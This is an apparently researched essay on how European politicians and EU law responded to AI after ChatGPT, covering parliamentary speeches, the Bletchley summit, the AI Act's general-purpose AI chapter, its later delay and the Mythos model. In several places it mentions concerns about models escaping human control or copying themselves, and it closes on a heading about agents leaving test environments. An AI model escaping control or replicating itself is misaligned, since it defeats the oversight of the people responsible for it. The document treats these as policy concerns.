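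This looks like the beginning of the polarisation that Poseliuzhna had not found, but only the radical left clearly preferred restriction. Of all the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% involved supporting or investing in AI, 21.8% regulating or restricting it, and 20.6% training. Members of governing parties were also more likely than opposition members to present AI as an opportunity, even after controlling for party family and country. Some of the optimism in parliamentary speech may therefore come from the responsibilities of governing.

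Chueri and Törnberg's data begin in 2023, so they cannot show what ChatGPT changed. The share of parliamentary speeches that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of those speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches about AI and work therefore rose from 0.19% of all speeches to 0.57%, which accounts for about 60% of the total increase. Other speeches about AI grew by less than a third as a share of all speeches. These figures combine all 33 parliaments in the data, and the European ones may differ.

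### Where politicians stayed quiet

Even at 1.70%, at most one speech in 59 mentioned AI. When discussing work, politicians rarely said what to do for people who lose their jobs to AI. Only 2.3% of the responses concerned compensation, such as unemployment benefits or shorter working hours, even though lost jobs and incomes made up 53.1% of what speakers said about threats. Many politicians evidently expected AI to destroy people's livelihoods, or at least said it might, without proposing to support their incomes.

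When politicians called for regulation in this area, they spoke most often about copyright and protection for creative workers and the media (36.1%). Algorithmic management of workers, together with platform work and human oversight, made up only 13.0%. Authors and musicians have well-organised representatives and an obvious complaint about generative AI. Warehouse workers and couriers had been supervised or assessed by software for years before ChatGPT, and its release may have drawn attention to other groups' problems.

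In parliament, radical-right parties said little about the risks of automation, although earlier research links exposure to automation with support for these parties. They mostly talked about national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. Bruinsma and colleagues found that politicians writing in Swedish opinion pages also often left discussion of the risks to others.

### Von der Leyen on extinction

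In her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2020, von der Leyen said that algorithms must not be a black box and that there must be clear rules if something went wrong. She promised a law. She still wanted legislation in her speech on 13 September 2023, but the danger she described was now extinction, and she read out the scientists' statement on it.

Von der Leyen spent only about 500 words of her 2023 speech on AI. She began with benefits for healthcare, productivity and the climate, then turned to "very real threats", for which her only example was the extinction statement. She said AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated, which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. Her three-part plan covered guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. For guardrails she offered the AI Act, which her Commission had proposed before ChatGPT's release.

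She wanted technology companies to sit on her proposed international panel alongside scientists and independent experts. She hoped companies would follow the AI Act's principles voluntarily until it applied. Elsewhere in the speech, she described AI as a challenge for the labour market and a technology that deserved more European money, without indicating that she also considered it a possible cause of extinction.

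A post on an Italian mailing list, *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*, called the quotation a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to regulate. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the statement she quoted, and companies usually prefer voluntary commitments. But many university scientists had also signed it, and von der Leyen used it to urge the quick adoption of a law that large companies were lobbying to weaken. The speech is better evidence that the scientists had got her attention than that the companies had.

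It also fits the finding about Parliament's narratives well. Von der Leyen named a far graver danger than before, then told a story of control in which European rules and international cooperation would deal with it.

### Britain's turn in 2023

The British government changed what it said more than the Commission did, and more quickly. It had mentioned the long-term risk of AGI in 2021, but only in passing. On 29 March 2023, the day newspapers reported the pause letter, it published a white paper on AI regulation that was mainly about encouraging innovation. It proposed no new law and asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness and transparency. Seven months later, Sunak was talking about the loss of human control.

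| Date | What the government said about extreme risks | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | It took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously | Published a strategy mostly about investment, skills and growth |
| March 2023 | Existential risk was an example of an unlikely but serious danger to monitor | Left regulation to existing bodies |
| May 2023 | Sunak had discussed "existential threats" with the heads of AI companies | Began to consider international action |
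| October 2023 | In the most extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely | Announced an AI Safety Institute |
| November 2023 | Advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Hosted the first AI Safety Summit and launched the institute |

The British government changed what it said about AI between late March and early June, when Sunak announced that Britain would host the summit. The pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement all came in those roughly ten weeks. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six days before they signed the statement. If the government had been reacting only to ChatGPT, it would more likely have concentrated on fraud, cheating and jobs. The British case is therefore the best European evidence that warnings changed what a government said and did, although some of the people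 who gave them were selling AI.

Sunak also wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, an attractive role for a country that had recently left the EU and had DeepMind in its capital. In April the government had put £100 million into a taskforce to help Britain safely build and use its own advanced models. In June it appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI". Under Hogarth, the taskforce turned to testing other people's models for dangers, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

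In a speech in London on 26 October, Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons, and repeated the scientists' statement on extinction. But he said people should not lose sleep over this yet, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. The institute could examine advanced models and publish its findings, but had no power to stop a company from releasing one. So the British government talked about extreme risks more than the EU did, and made fewer binding rules.

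The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. The Declaration mentioned bias and privacy but expressed particular concern that the most capable general-purpose models might be misused or escape their makers' control. It did not use the word "extinction". Of the EU's 27 member states, only France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain signed in their own right, so the Declaration is weak evidence of what most European governments thought. The United States announced its own safety institute that week, and according to the AI Index, France, Germany, Italy and the EU were among those that pledged safety institutes the following May.

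Governments that took part in the summit did not necessarily talk about catastrophe. Albert Rösti, the Swiss communications minister, attended and told a Sunday newspaper a few days later that Switzerland needed to regulate AI. Swissinfo's *Switzerland needs AI regulation, says communications minister* reports that he wanted an appeals body and warned against hindering innovation. A later report from his ministry, the Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), says that AI had reached the general public with ChatGPT at the latest. The legal challenge it puts first is how to make AI-based decisions transparent and traceable.

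## Whether the attention changed the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI that was not in the Commission's April 2021 proposal. Although ChatGPT was released between the proposal and the final Act, national governments had already been drafting rules on general-purpose AI for a year. Judging what the attention changed therefore requires estimating which rules the Act would have contained if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

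Attention to AI risk could have led lawmakers to include general-purpose AI in the Act, impose stricter duties on its developers, or mention extreme risks such as loss of control. These effects need not occur together, because a law can cover a technology without regulating it strictly, and can have strict rules on privacy or copyright without mentioning catastrophe.

### What governments had drafted before the launch

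The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, and a language model has no particular purpose. As the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* points out, this in effect exempted the developers of general-purpose models from several requirements. For example, if a start-up built software for ranking job applicants on a larger company's language model, the start-up would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, because recruitment is a high-risk use, but the larger company would not. OpenAI would have had to do little more than make sure that people knew they were talking to a machine.

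The Council of the EU made the first changes, adding an exemption for general-purpose AI to the text a year before ChatGPT's release. Member governments hold the Council's presidency in six-month turns, and the presidency writes the compromise drafts. Slovenia's progress report of November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), announced a new title on general-purpose AI. Anyone who gave such a system a specific purpose and sold it for that purpose would count as its provider, so the start-up would still have had to meet the obligations. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the draft's examples of general functions, including translation and "question answering".

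France reversed this six months later. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that the French draft deleted the Slovenian article and applied some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes. Under this draft, the larger company in the example would have shared responsibility with the start-up. Governments discussed the draft on 17 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Czech presidency reworked the main article again that September, as a draft from the Council of the EU (2022) shows.

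The Czechs' final version appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a note dated five days before ChatGPT's release. Its definition of AI includes "generative AI systems". Developers of general-purpose systems that might serve a high-risk use would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had adapted these to such systems in a separate legal act, due within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Developers could avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse, and a company with millions of anonymous users would have found it hard to argue that it expected no misuse.

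The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved this text on 18 November and sent it to ministers without changes. Ministers adopted it as the Council's position on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT cannot have influenced the text, because governments had settled it 12 days before the launch.

By then, lobbyists had also taken up the subject. In May 2022 the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* recommended changes to the definitions and to the new French articles. The institute argued that AI could progress very quickly and that the law had to be ready for it, and it issued a revised version of the paper in August. OpenAI, by contrast, told EU officials in September 2022 that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that the American magazine *Time* later obtained. The employers'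 federation BusinessEurope objected that broad rules on general-purpose AI contradicted the law's risk-based approach, would cut Europe off from useful systems, and needed an impact assessment first.

The Act would therefore very probably have covered general-purpose AI even without ChatGPT. Parliament still had to agree, and negotiators could have traded the articles away, but every government had accepted them and Parliament generally wanted more regulation than the Council did. This is the best evidence in the comparison that Europe was already paying attention, although the attention came from officials and lobbyists working on the Act, not from the public.

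### How surprised were the legislators?

Other evidence suggests that ChatGPT caught legislators unprepared. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) states that the popularity of such systems surprised legislators. *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023), a Reuters report published by The Express Tribune, states that generative AI did not feature prominently in lawmakers' plans as late as February 2023, and that the Commission's 108-page proposal used the word "chatbot" only once.

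The count of "chatbot" is weak evidence about 2023 because it comes from a 2021 document. The claim about February is harder to reconcile with the Council's drafts. The most likely explanation is that the claim describes Parliament much better than the Council. The governments had finished their text, while MEPs were still negotiating theirs and didn't produce detailed rules on the models behind chatbots until the spring. People can also be surprised by how popular a technology becomes even if they have been discussing it for a year.

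Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, presented their ideas on general-purpose AI on 14 March 2023, according to Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023). The press began to cover the pause letter two weeks later, so the letter did not start Parliament's work. ChatGPT may have, but MEPs would have needed a position on the Council's articles anyway before they could negotiate with governments. Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reports that by mid-April it was certain that the law would cover models such as ChatGPT's, but not how.

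On 17 April, 12 MEPs working on the Act published an open letter headed as a call to action from the European Parliament (2023), though they signed it as individuals. They came from five political groups and included Kim van Sparrentak and Kosma Złotowski, the Green and the conservative who had taken very different views of biased algorithms in 2021.

The MEPs wrote that AI was advancing faster and less predictably than policymakers had expected. The rapid improvement of powerful AI and the public's access to it had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". They thought a law about specific high-risk uses was not enough, so they promised rules tailored to foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. They also called on von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a world summit on very powerful AI, and on companies to keep control of the AI they were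 building.

The EU lawmakers also mentioned the pause letter, sharing some of its concerns and its core message that powerful AI needed political attention, but disagreeing with its "more alarmist statements". Max Tegmark, who initiated the letter, was still delighted. Inquirer's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that a key goal was to bring the conversation about regulation into the mainstream.

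The MEPs' account of their motives fits the order of events, though politicians' accounts of this kind are not always reliable. They said public access to AI had made them reconsider, and they treated the pause letter as something to reply to. The letter may have made them more willing to talk about "very powerful" AI and a summit, but their promise of rules for foundation models followed from work that Benifei and Tudorache had already begun.

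The Act's timetable made it easier for ChatGPT to have an effect. Parliament's committees had planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023 but did not agree their text until 11 May. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year later, the law might have been nearly finished. But without ChatGPT, another company might well have released a popular chatbot while Parliament was still negotiating, which could have caused a similar reaction.

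### Parliament's version

Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), a post on a law firm's blog, called these obligations perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. The full Parliament adopted them on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

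MEPs put the duties on the model's developer, regardless of how its customers used the model. The larger company in the recruitment example would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test the model's performance, safety and cybersecurity, and document it before the start-up built anything. Gstrein and colleagues report that Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser who had found the Future of Life Institute's team pragmatic, said Parliament wanted to deal with problems such as language bias early in development so that they would not pass into every product built on a model.

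Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* describes two further duties for developers of generative models, who had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used for training. The copyright duty is probably the clearest sign that the public debate influenced Parliament's text. Writers and artists had been complaining about generative AI since December 2022, and the Council's articles on general-purpose AI, drafted before then, did not cover copyright.

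### Who lobbied for what

Many groups lobbied on the Act in 2023, and some of those that wanted the same rules disagreed about why they were needed.

| Group | What it wanted | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | General-purpose AI rules that also cover foundation models and generative AI | Risks from rapid progress in AI |
| AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and other researchers | Regulation throughout a model's life, with no exemption for its original developer | Serious risks that later users of a model cannot fix |
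| AlgorithmWatch | Binding precautions for general-purpose AI | Harm that people already suffer |
| Amnesty International and other rights groups | Limits on AI in policing, migration and national security | Fundamental rights |
| DOT Europe, a technology industry group | No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose AI | Innovation |

A rule that places duties on developers is poor evidence that fear of extinction influenced the law, because people who cared only about discrimination also had good reason to want it. AlgorithmWatch called the talk of AI doom a "red herring" and then asked Germany and the EU to regulate the same models that worried the people it was criticising. Gebru's institute had rejected the pause letter, but she and 57 others signed a call for duties on the original developers, and the Future of Life Institute also wanted such duties.

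DOT Europe, an industry group, complained that hype and confusion were leading people to demand restrictive rules out of fear of a few applications. The group has an interest in describing its opponents as panicking, but the complaint shows that some companies thought public attention was making the law stricter.

Some lobbying had little to do with chatbots. The open letter in Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023) urged Benifei and Tudorache to keep Parliament's protections in law enforcement and migration. These subjects stayed in the negotiations after foundation models became prominent. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note from the same month, has about six pages on foundation models and their supervision and about six on banned uses,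 policing and national security. This is weak evidence against the claim that powerful AI distracted legislators from present harms, since equal space in one note does not mean equal effort.

### The dispute of November 2023

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission had to merge two different sets of rules. Spain, which held the presidency, suggested in its October note that developers of all foundation models should have basic transparency duties. Developers of "very capable" models would also have to assess and reduce "systemic risk" and have outside specialists try to make the models misbehave. Spain also wanted a new AI Office within the Commission to supervise them.

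France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper that called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report published by Inquirer. Developers would publish model cards, short documents that explain how a model works and what it can and cannot do, but would face no sanctions at first. The governments argued that the danger lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology, and that the Act should regulate only the applications. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, linked this approach to Europe's chances of playing "in the top AI league".

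Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, attributed the change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. The best known were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which both built foundation models. Mistral was founded in April 2023, so the boom that followed ChatGPT had helped to create a company with a reason to oppose strict rules, while also giving the public a reason to want them. France had added general-purpose AI to the draft law 18 months earlier, when it held the EU Council presidency, but a presidency drafts compromises for all member states and may not agree with them.

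On 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government that a law weakened in this way would be a "historic failure". The same day, the presidency sent governments a compromise, in another Council of the EU document titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It kept two levels of duty but described the obligations as "very limited", and it would let developers show compliance by following a code of practice. A footnote suggested referring to model cards.

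The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, dated 6 December 2023, added an exemption for most open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to use and modify. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after 36 hours of talks that Gstrein and colleagues call unprecedented.

### The two levels of duty

The final Act speaks only of general-purpose AI and drops Parliament's separate term "foundation model". Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists what every developer of a general-purpose model must do:

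- keep technical documentation for the AI Office;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training material.

Developers of open-source models need only meet the two duties on copyright and training material, unless their models pose a systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could affect the whole EU market, through their wide reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also evaluate the models, protect them against cyberattacks, assess and reduce the risk, and report serious incidents.

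The Act presumes that a model belongs at this higher level if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The presidency's October note explains that negotiators used this measure because nobody yet had reliable tools to predict or measure what the most advanced models could do, and models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. A developer can argue that its model should not count despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that is equally capable or influential.

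In the compromise of 28 November, the threshold was still 10<sup>26</sup>, ten times the final figure, with 10,000 registered business users as an alternative test. The final figure was about the amount of computation people thought had been used to train GPT-4. GPT-4 would have fallen below the earlier threshold, although it could still have counted because of its business users, its tested capabilities or a decision by the AI Office. Lowering the threshold made the law stricter in the last days of negotiation, but in early 2024 Verfassungsblog still expected it to cover fewer than a handful of existing models. The blog also criticised the threshold for measuring a model's technical size rather than its effect on society. A modest model that thousands of employers use to select staff could do more harm than a huge one that few people use.

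### Did the duties become stricter?

The final rules are stricter than the Commission's proposal, which had none for general-purpose AI. But the proposal is the wrong comparison for judging ChatGPT's effect, because governments had already moved beyond it. Compared with the Council's position of December 2022, the result is mixed:

| | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
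| Who has duties | Developers of systems that might serve a high-risk use | Developers of all foundation models | Developers of all general-purpose models |
| Duty to reduce risks | Yes, once the Commission had adapted the requirements | Yes | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Copyright and training material | No specific duty | Summary of copyrighted material | Copyright policy and summary of training material |
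| Open-source models | Covered | Covered | Mostly exempt, unless they pose a systemic risk |

For most general-purpose models, the final Act may well be more lenient than the text governments agreed before ChatGPT. In the recruitment example, the larger company must give the start-up information, but if its model is below the threshold, the chapter does not require it to make the model less biased. Under the Council's text, the company might have had to reduce the bias, unless it had validly ruled out high-risk uses.

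The comparison is uncertain because the Commission would have decided later how the Council's requirements applied. It could have loosened them, and industry would certainly have asked it to. The final Act has duties that take effect without such a decision, and a central office supervises them. So the attention probably made the law stricter for the largest models and clearer for the rest, and added duties on copyright. There is no good evidence that it made the law stricter for general-purpose AI as a whole.

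### How extreme risks entered the text

Expert warnings most plausibly affected the Act's rules on systemic risk. Parliament's version of June 2023 imposed the same duties on all foundation models, with no separate level for the most capable ones. That level appeared in the autumn, after the extinction statement and von der Leyen's speech, and while Britain was preparing the Bletchley summit. Spain's October note listed a "risk to life or public health at large" and massive disinformation that harms democracy as examples of systemic risk. The note also included cooperation on a British proposal for international safety testing among the AI Office's possible tasks.

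The idea also had an older European source, the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online platforms. It already required the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to assess "systemic risks". Spain's note suggested the same number as one test for widely used AI systems. Officials who wanted stricter duties for a few very large companies could therefore copy a recent law, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

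The wording of the final Act is better evidence of outside influence. Recital 110, which explains what systemic risk may include, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. The recital's references to chemical, biological and nuclear risks and to models that copy themselves closely follow a code of conduct that the G7 group of rich democracies published two days before the Bletchley summit. The recital attributes these concerns to "international approaches". It does not mention extinction. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but do not themselves create duties.

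These passages reflect the warnings of scientists and AI companies more than the complaints of ChatGPT's users. Governments had taken up those warnings at Bletchley Park and in the G7. But the passages might not have been included without ChatGPT, which helped to make governments listen.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes the extreme risks much more specifically. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with contributions from nearly 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and public bodies. The most direct link between the warnings of 2023 and the EU's rules is one of those experts, Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement and chaired the group on technical measures against systemic risk.

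The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a longer one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Developers who sign the safety chapter must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They describe how each could come about, test the model for it, estimate its likelihood and severity, and compare the result with limits they set beforehand. If the risk is above the limit, they must reduce it before they release the model. They report all this to the AI Office, though the public sees little of it.

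Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it meets the Act's binding duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Each developer sets its own limits for acceptable risk, so even here the self-regulation that France, Germany and Italy had wanted partly survived.

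## Whether the attention lasted after 2023

People often lose interest in a public problem long before anybody has solved it. The American economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, wrote that his country's public attention "rarely remains sharply focused upon any one domestic issue for very long". He called the usual pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

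1. The problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest gradually falls as people grow discouraged or bored, and another issue usually takes its place.
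5. The problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals. The institutions that people set up during the alarm often survive, and attention stays higher on average than before the cycle began.

The first two stages are easy to recognise in Europe. Before ChatGPT's release, a few officials and experts worried about AI, but most people did not. In 2023, people were alarmed but also confident that rules would keep AI under control. If the rest of the cycle applies, politicians should have begun to recognise the burdens of those rules in the following year or two, and interest should then have faded.

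Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, most likely those that hurt only a minority, whose cause benefits a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting enough to hold people's interest. Biased recruitment software meets all three conditions. Extinction risk does not meet the first, because it threatens everybody, or the third, because AI companies keep producing dramatic news. If Downs was right, European concern about present harms should have faded faster than concern about extreme risks.

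The cycle is only a rough description. Critics say it has too many stages and neglects how one issue can draw attention to another or away from it. Downs also had in mind problems such as air pollution, which may change little while people lose interest in them. But AI models were far more capable in 2026 than in 2023, so Europeans had new things to react to.

### The turn to competitiveness

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness at von der Leyen's request. Draghi argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States largely because it had missed the growth of the internet industry, and that AI gave it a chance to catch up. He called for at least €750 billion of extra investment a year. He also cited the AI Act as an example of a law that dictates business practices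 in advance to prevent possible harm, and pointed out that some leading models already exceeded its computing threshold, as negotiators had intended.

EU leaders took up the report quickly. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 press release from the Council of the EU, they asked the EU's institutions in October 2024 to act on it, and in November they called for a "simplification revolution". From February 2025 the Commission put forward ten packages to simplify EU law, on subjects from farming to chemicals. These leaders wanted to loosen many laws besides the AI Act, so their wish to loosen the Act is weaker evidence that they had stopped worrying about AI than if they had singled the Act out.

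The change of tone was obvious at the AI summit that France and India hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Investment got most of the publicity. French president Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France, most of it private, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A few weeks earlier, an international group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio had published a long report on the dangers of advanced AI, but the summit's declaration contains little about them. About 60 countries signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. One of Britain's stated reasons was that the text did too little on national security, so its refusal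 does not show that it was indifferent to the dangers.

On 11 February the Commission also announced that it would withdraw its proposal for an AI liability directive. It had proposed the directive in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, to help people suing over harm caused by AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault led to the harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise.

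The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Supporters of the withdrawal could also point to the EU's general law on defective products, which the EU had just revised to cover software. But that law deals with injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would be of little use to someone who had lost a job offer because of biased software. Axel Voss, the German MEP in charge of the proposal, accused the Commission of giving in to big technology companies.

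On 14 February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The change suggests that the government cared more about some risks than others, although people often cite it as a sign that Britain had lost interest in AI risk. The government dropped bias, a present harm, but the institute went on studying whether advanced models might escape human control.

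Britain's wider AI policy turned towards growth. In January 2025 the government adopted a plan with 50 recommendations for building data centres and spreading the use of AI. The government had said in July 2024, just after Labour won the general election, that it would seek binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

Downs's third stage describes European governments fairly well, since they had begun to see the rules as a cost. His fourth stage fits badly, because politicians did not lose interest in AI. Chueri and Törnberg found that the share of parliamentary speeches mentioning it was still growing in early 2026. The way politicians discussed AI had changed more than the attention they gave it. They spoke more about an industry that Europe might lose, though this theme dated back to the 2017 robotics resolution.

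### The delay to the AI Act

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In September Draghi called for a pause limited to the rules on high-risk uses, and on 19 November the Commission proposed one in a package called the digital omnibus.

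The Commission had a practical reason as well as a political one. Companies can show that they meet the high-risk requirements by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies had not finished writing them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards only in October 2026. Without the standards, a maker of recruitment software would have had to work out what the law's general wording required.

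The two MEPs who led Parliament's work on the omnibus described it differently. In *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said they were "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" so that technology companies would stay in Europe. Three years earlier, the best-known call for a pause had been to pause AI development. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said the aim was legal certainty and that the Act's architecture would remain.

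Critics attacked the proposal from both sides. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, called it a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy and warned that a biased model could deny people a loan without their knowledge (Euronews, 2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thought that the Act demanded too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were mostly cosmetic. On that view, the EU should have rewritten the badly designed rules instead of postponing them.

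The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary. It changed some dates and left others alone:

| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
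| Requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose AI | August 2026 | August 2026 |

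The delay mostly affected protections against present harms, which the Commission had designed before ChatGPT's release. The chapter on general-purpose AI, which contains the Act's rules on extreme risks, kept its timetable. Downs's conditions would predict this difference, but a simpler explanation is that developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow, while companies with high-risk systems were still waiting for their standards.

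The new ban shows that a present harm could still get a quick response. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the ban followed a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users had got Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children. The victims were identifiable and the harm was easy to understand, which is seldom true of bias in a hiring system.

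Support in Parliament for the law loosening the AI Act fell as it moved forward. In March 2026 MEPs adopted their negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. On 16 June they approved the final text by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The share in favour fell from 89% to 65%, although the number of votes against rose only slightly. Some MEPs may have disliked the deal with governments, which meant the Act would no longer apply directly to machinery. The abstentions could also reflect unease about loosening the Act when AI had become more alarming that spring, but there is no direct evidence of that.

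### A model that few Europeans could use

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Mythos, only to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. European financial officials reacted within weeks. ECB supervisors were preparing to ask banks how ready they were for cyberattacks that Mythos might make easier, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that people had to prevent misuse of the technology. He added that "all relevant institutions should have access" to it, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

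Nagel worried both about what the model could do and about European banks lacking access to it. A bank that can run Mythos on its own software can fix flaws before an attacker finds them, and most of the banks that could do this were American. The competitiveness argument of 2024 and 2025 therefore became part of the debate about danger.

The EU's institutions spent five months trying to get access to Mythos. On 6 May a committee of the European Parliament held a hearing on the model. Anthropic declined to attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told MEPs that other models would soon have similar abilities and would strain Europe's capacity to defend itself. Hans de Vries, a former member of the management board of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity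 agency, expected a few painful years but said that advanced AI was not "security's doomsday". Despina Spanou, a Commission official, reminded MEPs that very few member states had yet to put an existing EU cybersecurity law into force, and that the law would help against any model.

The three treated Mythos as a serious example of a familiar problem, much as Italy's Garante had treated ChatGPT as a privacy matter in 2023, and none of them talked about extinction. On 7 May, the day after the hearing, Parliament and governments reached their provisional deal to delay the high-risk rules. Downs's stages come one after another, but in the same week the EU was alarmed by one part of AI and impatient with the cost of regulating another.

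OpenAI used the dispute to offer the Commission access to its own model with similar abilities. Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco at the end of May to meet Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic then offered ENISA access, but on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the agency still did not have it, because of an American export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA obtained Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners had received it.

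Mythos drew attention in Europe even though almost no one there could use it, and European officials complained about this, among other things. That counts against the view that people must be able to try a system before it draws attention. Public access may still matter for public attention, because the people who reacted most visibly to Mythos were bank supervisors, cybersecurity staff, MEPs and commissioners, whose jobs already included thinking about such threats.

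### Agents that left their test environments

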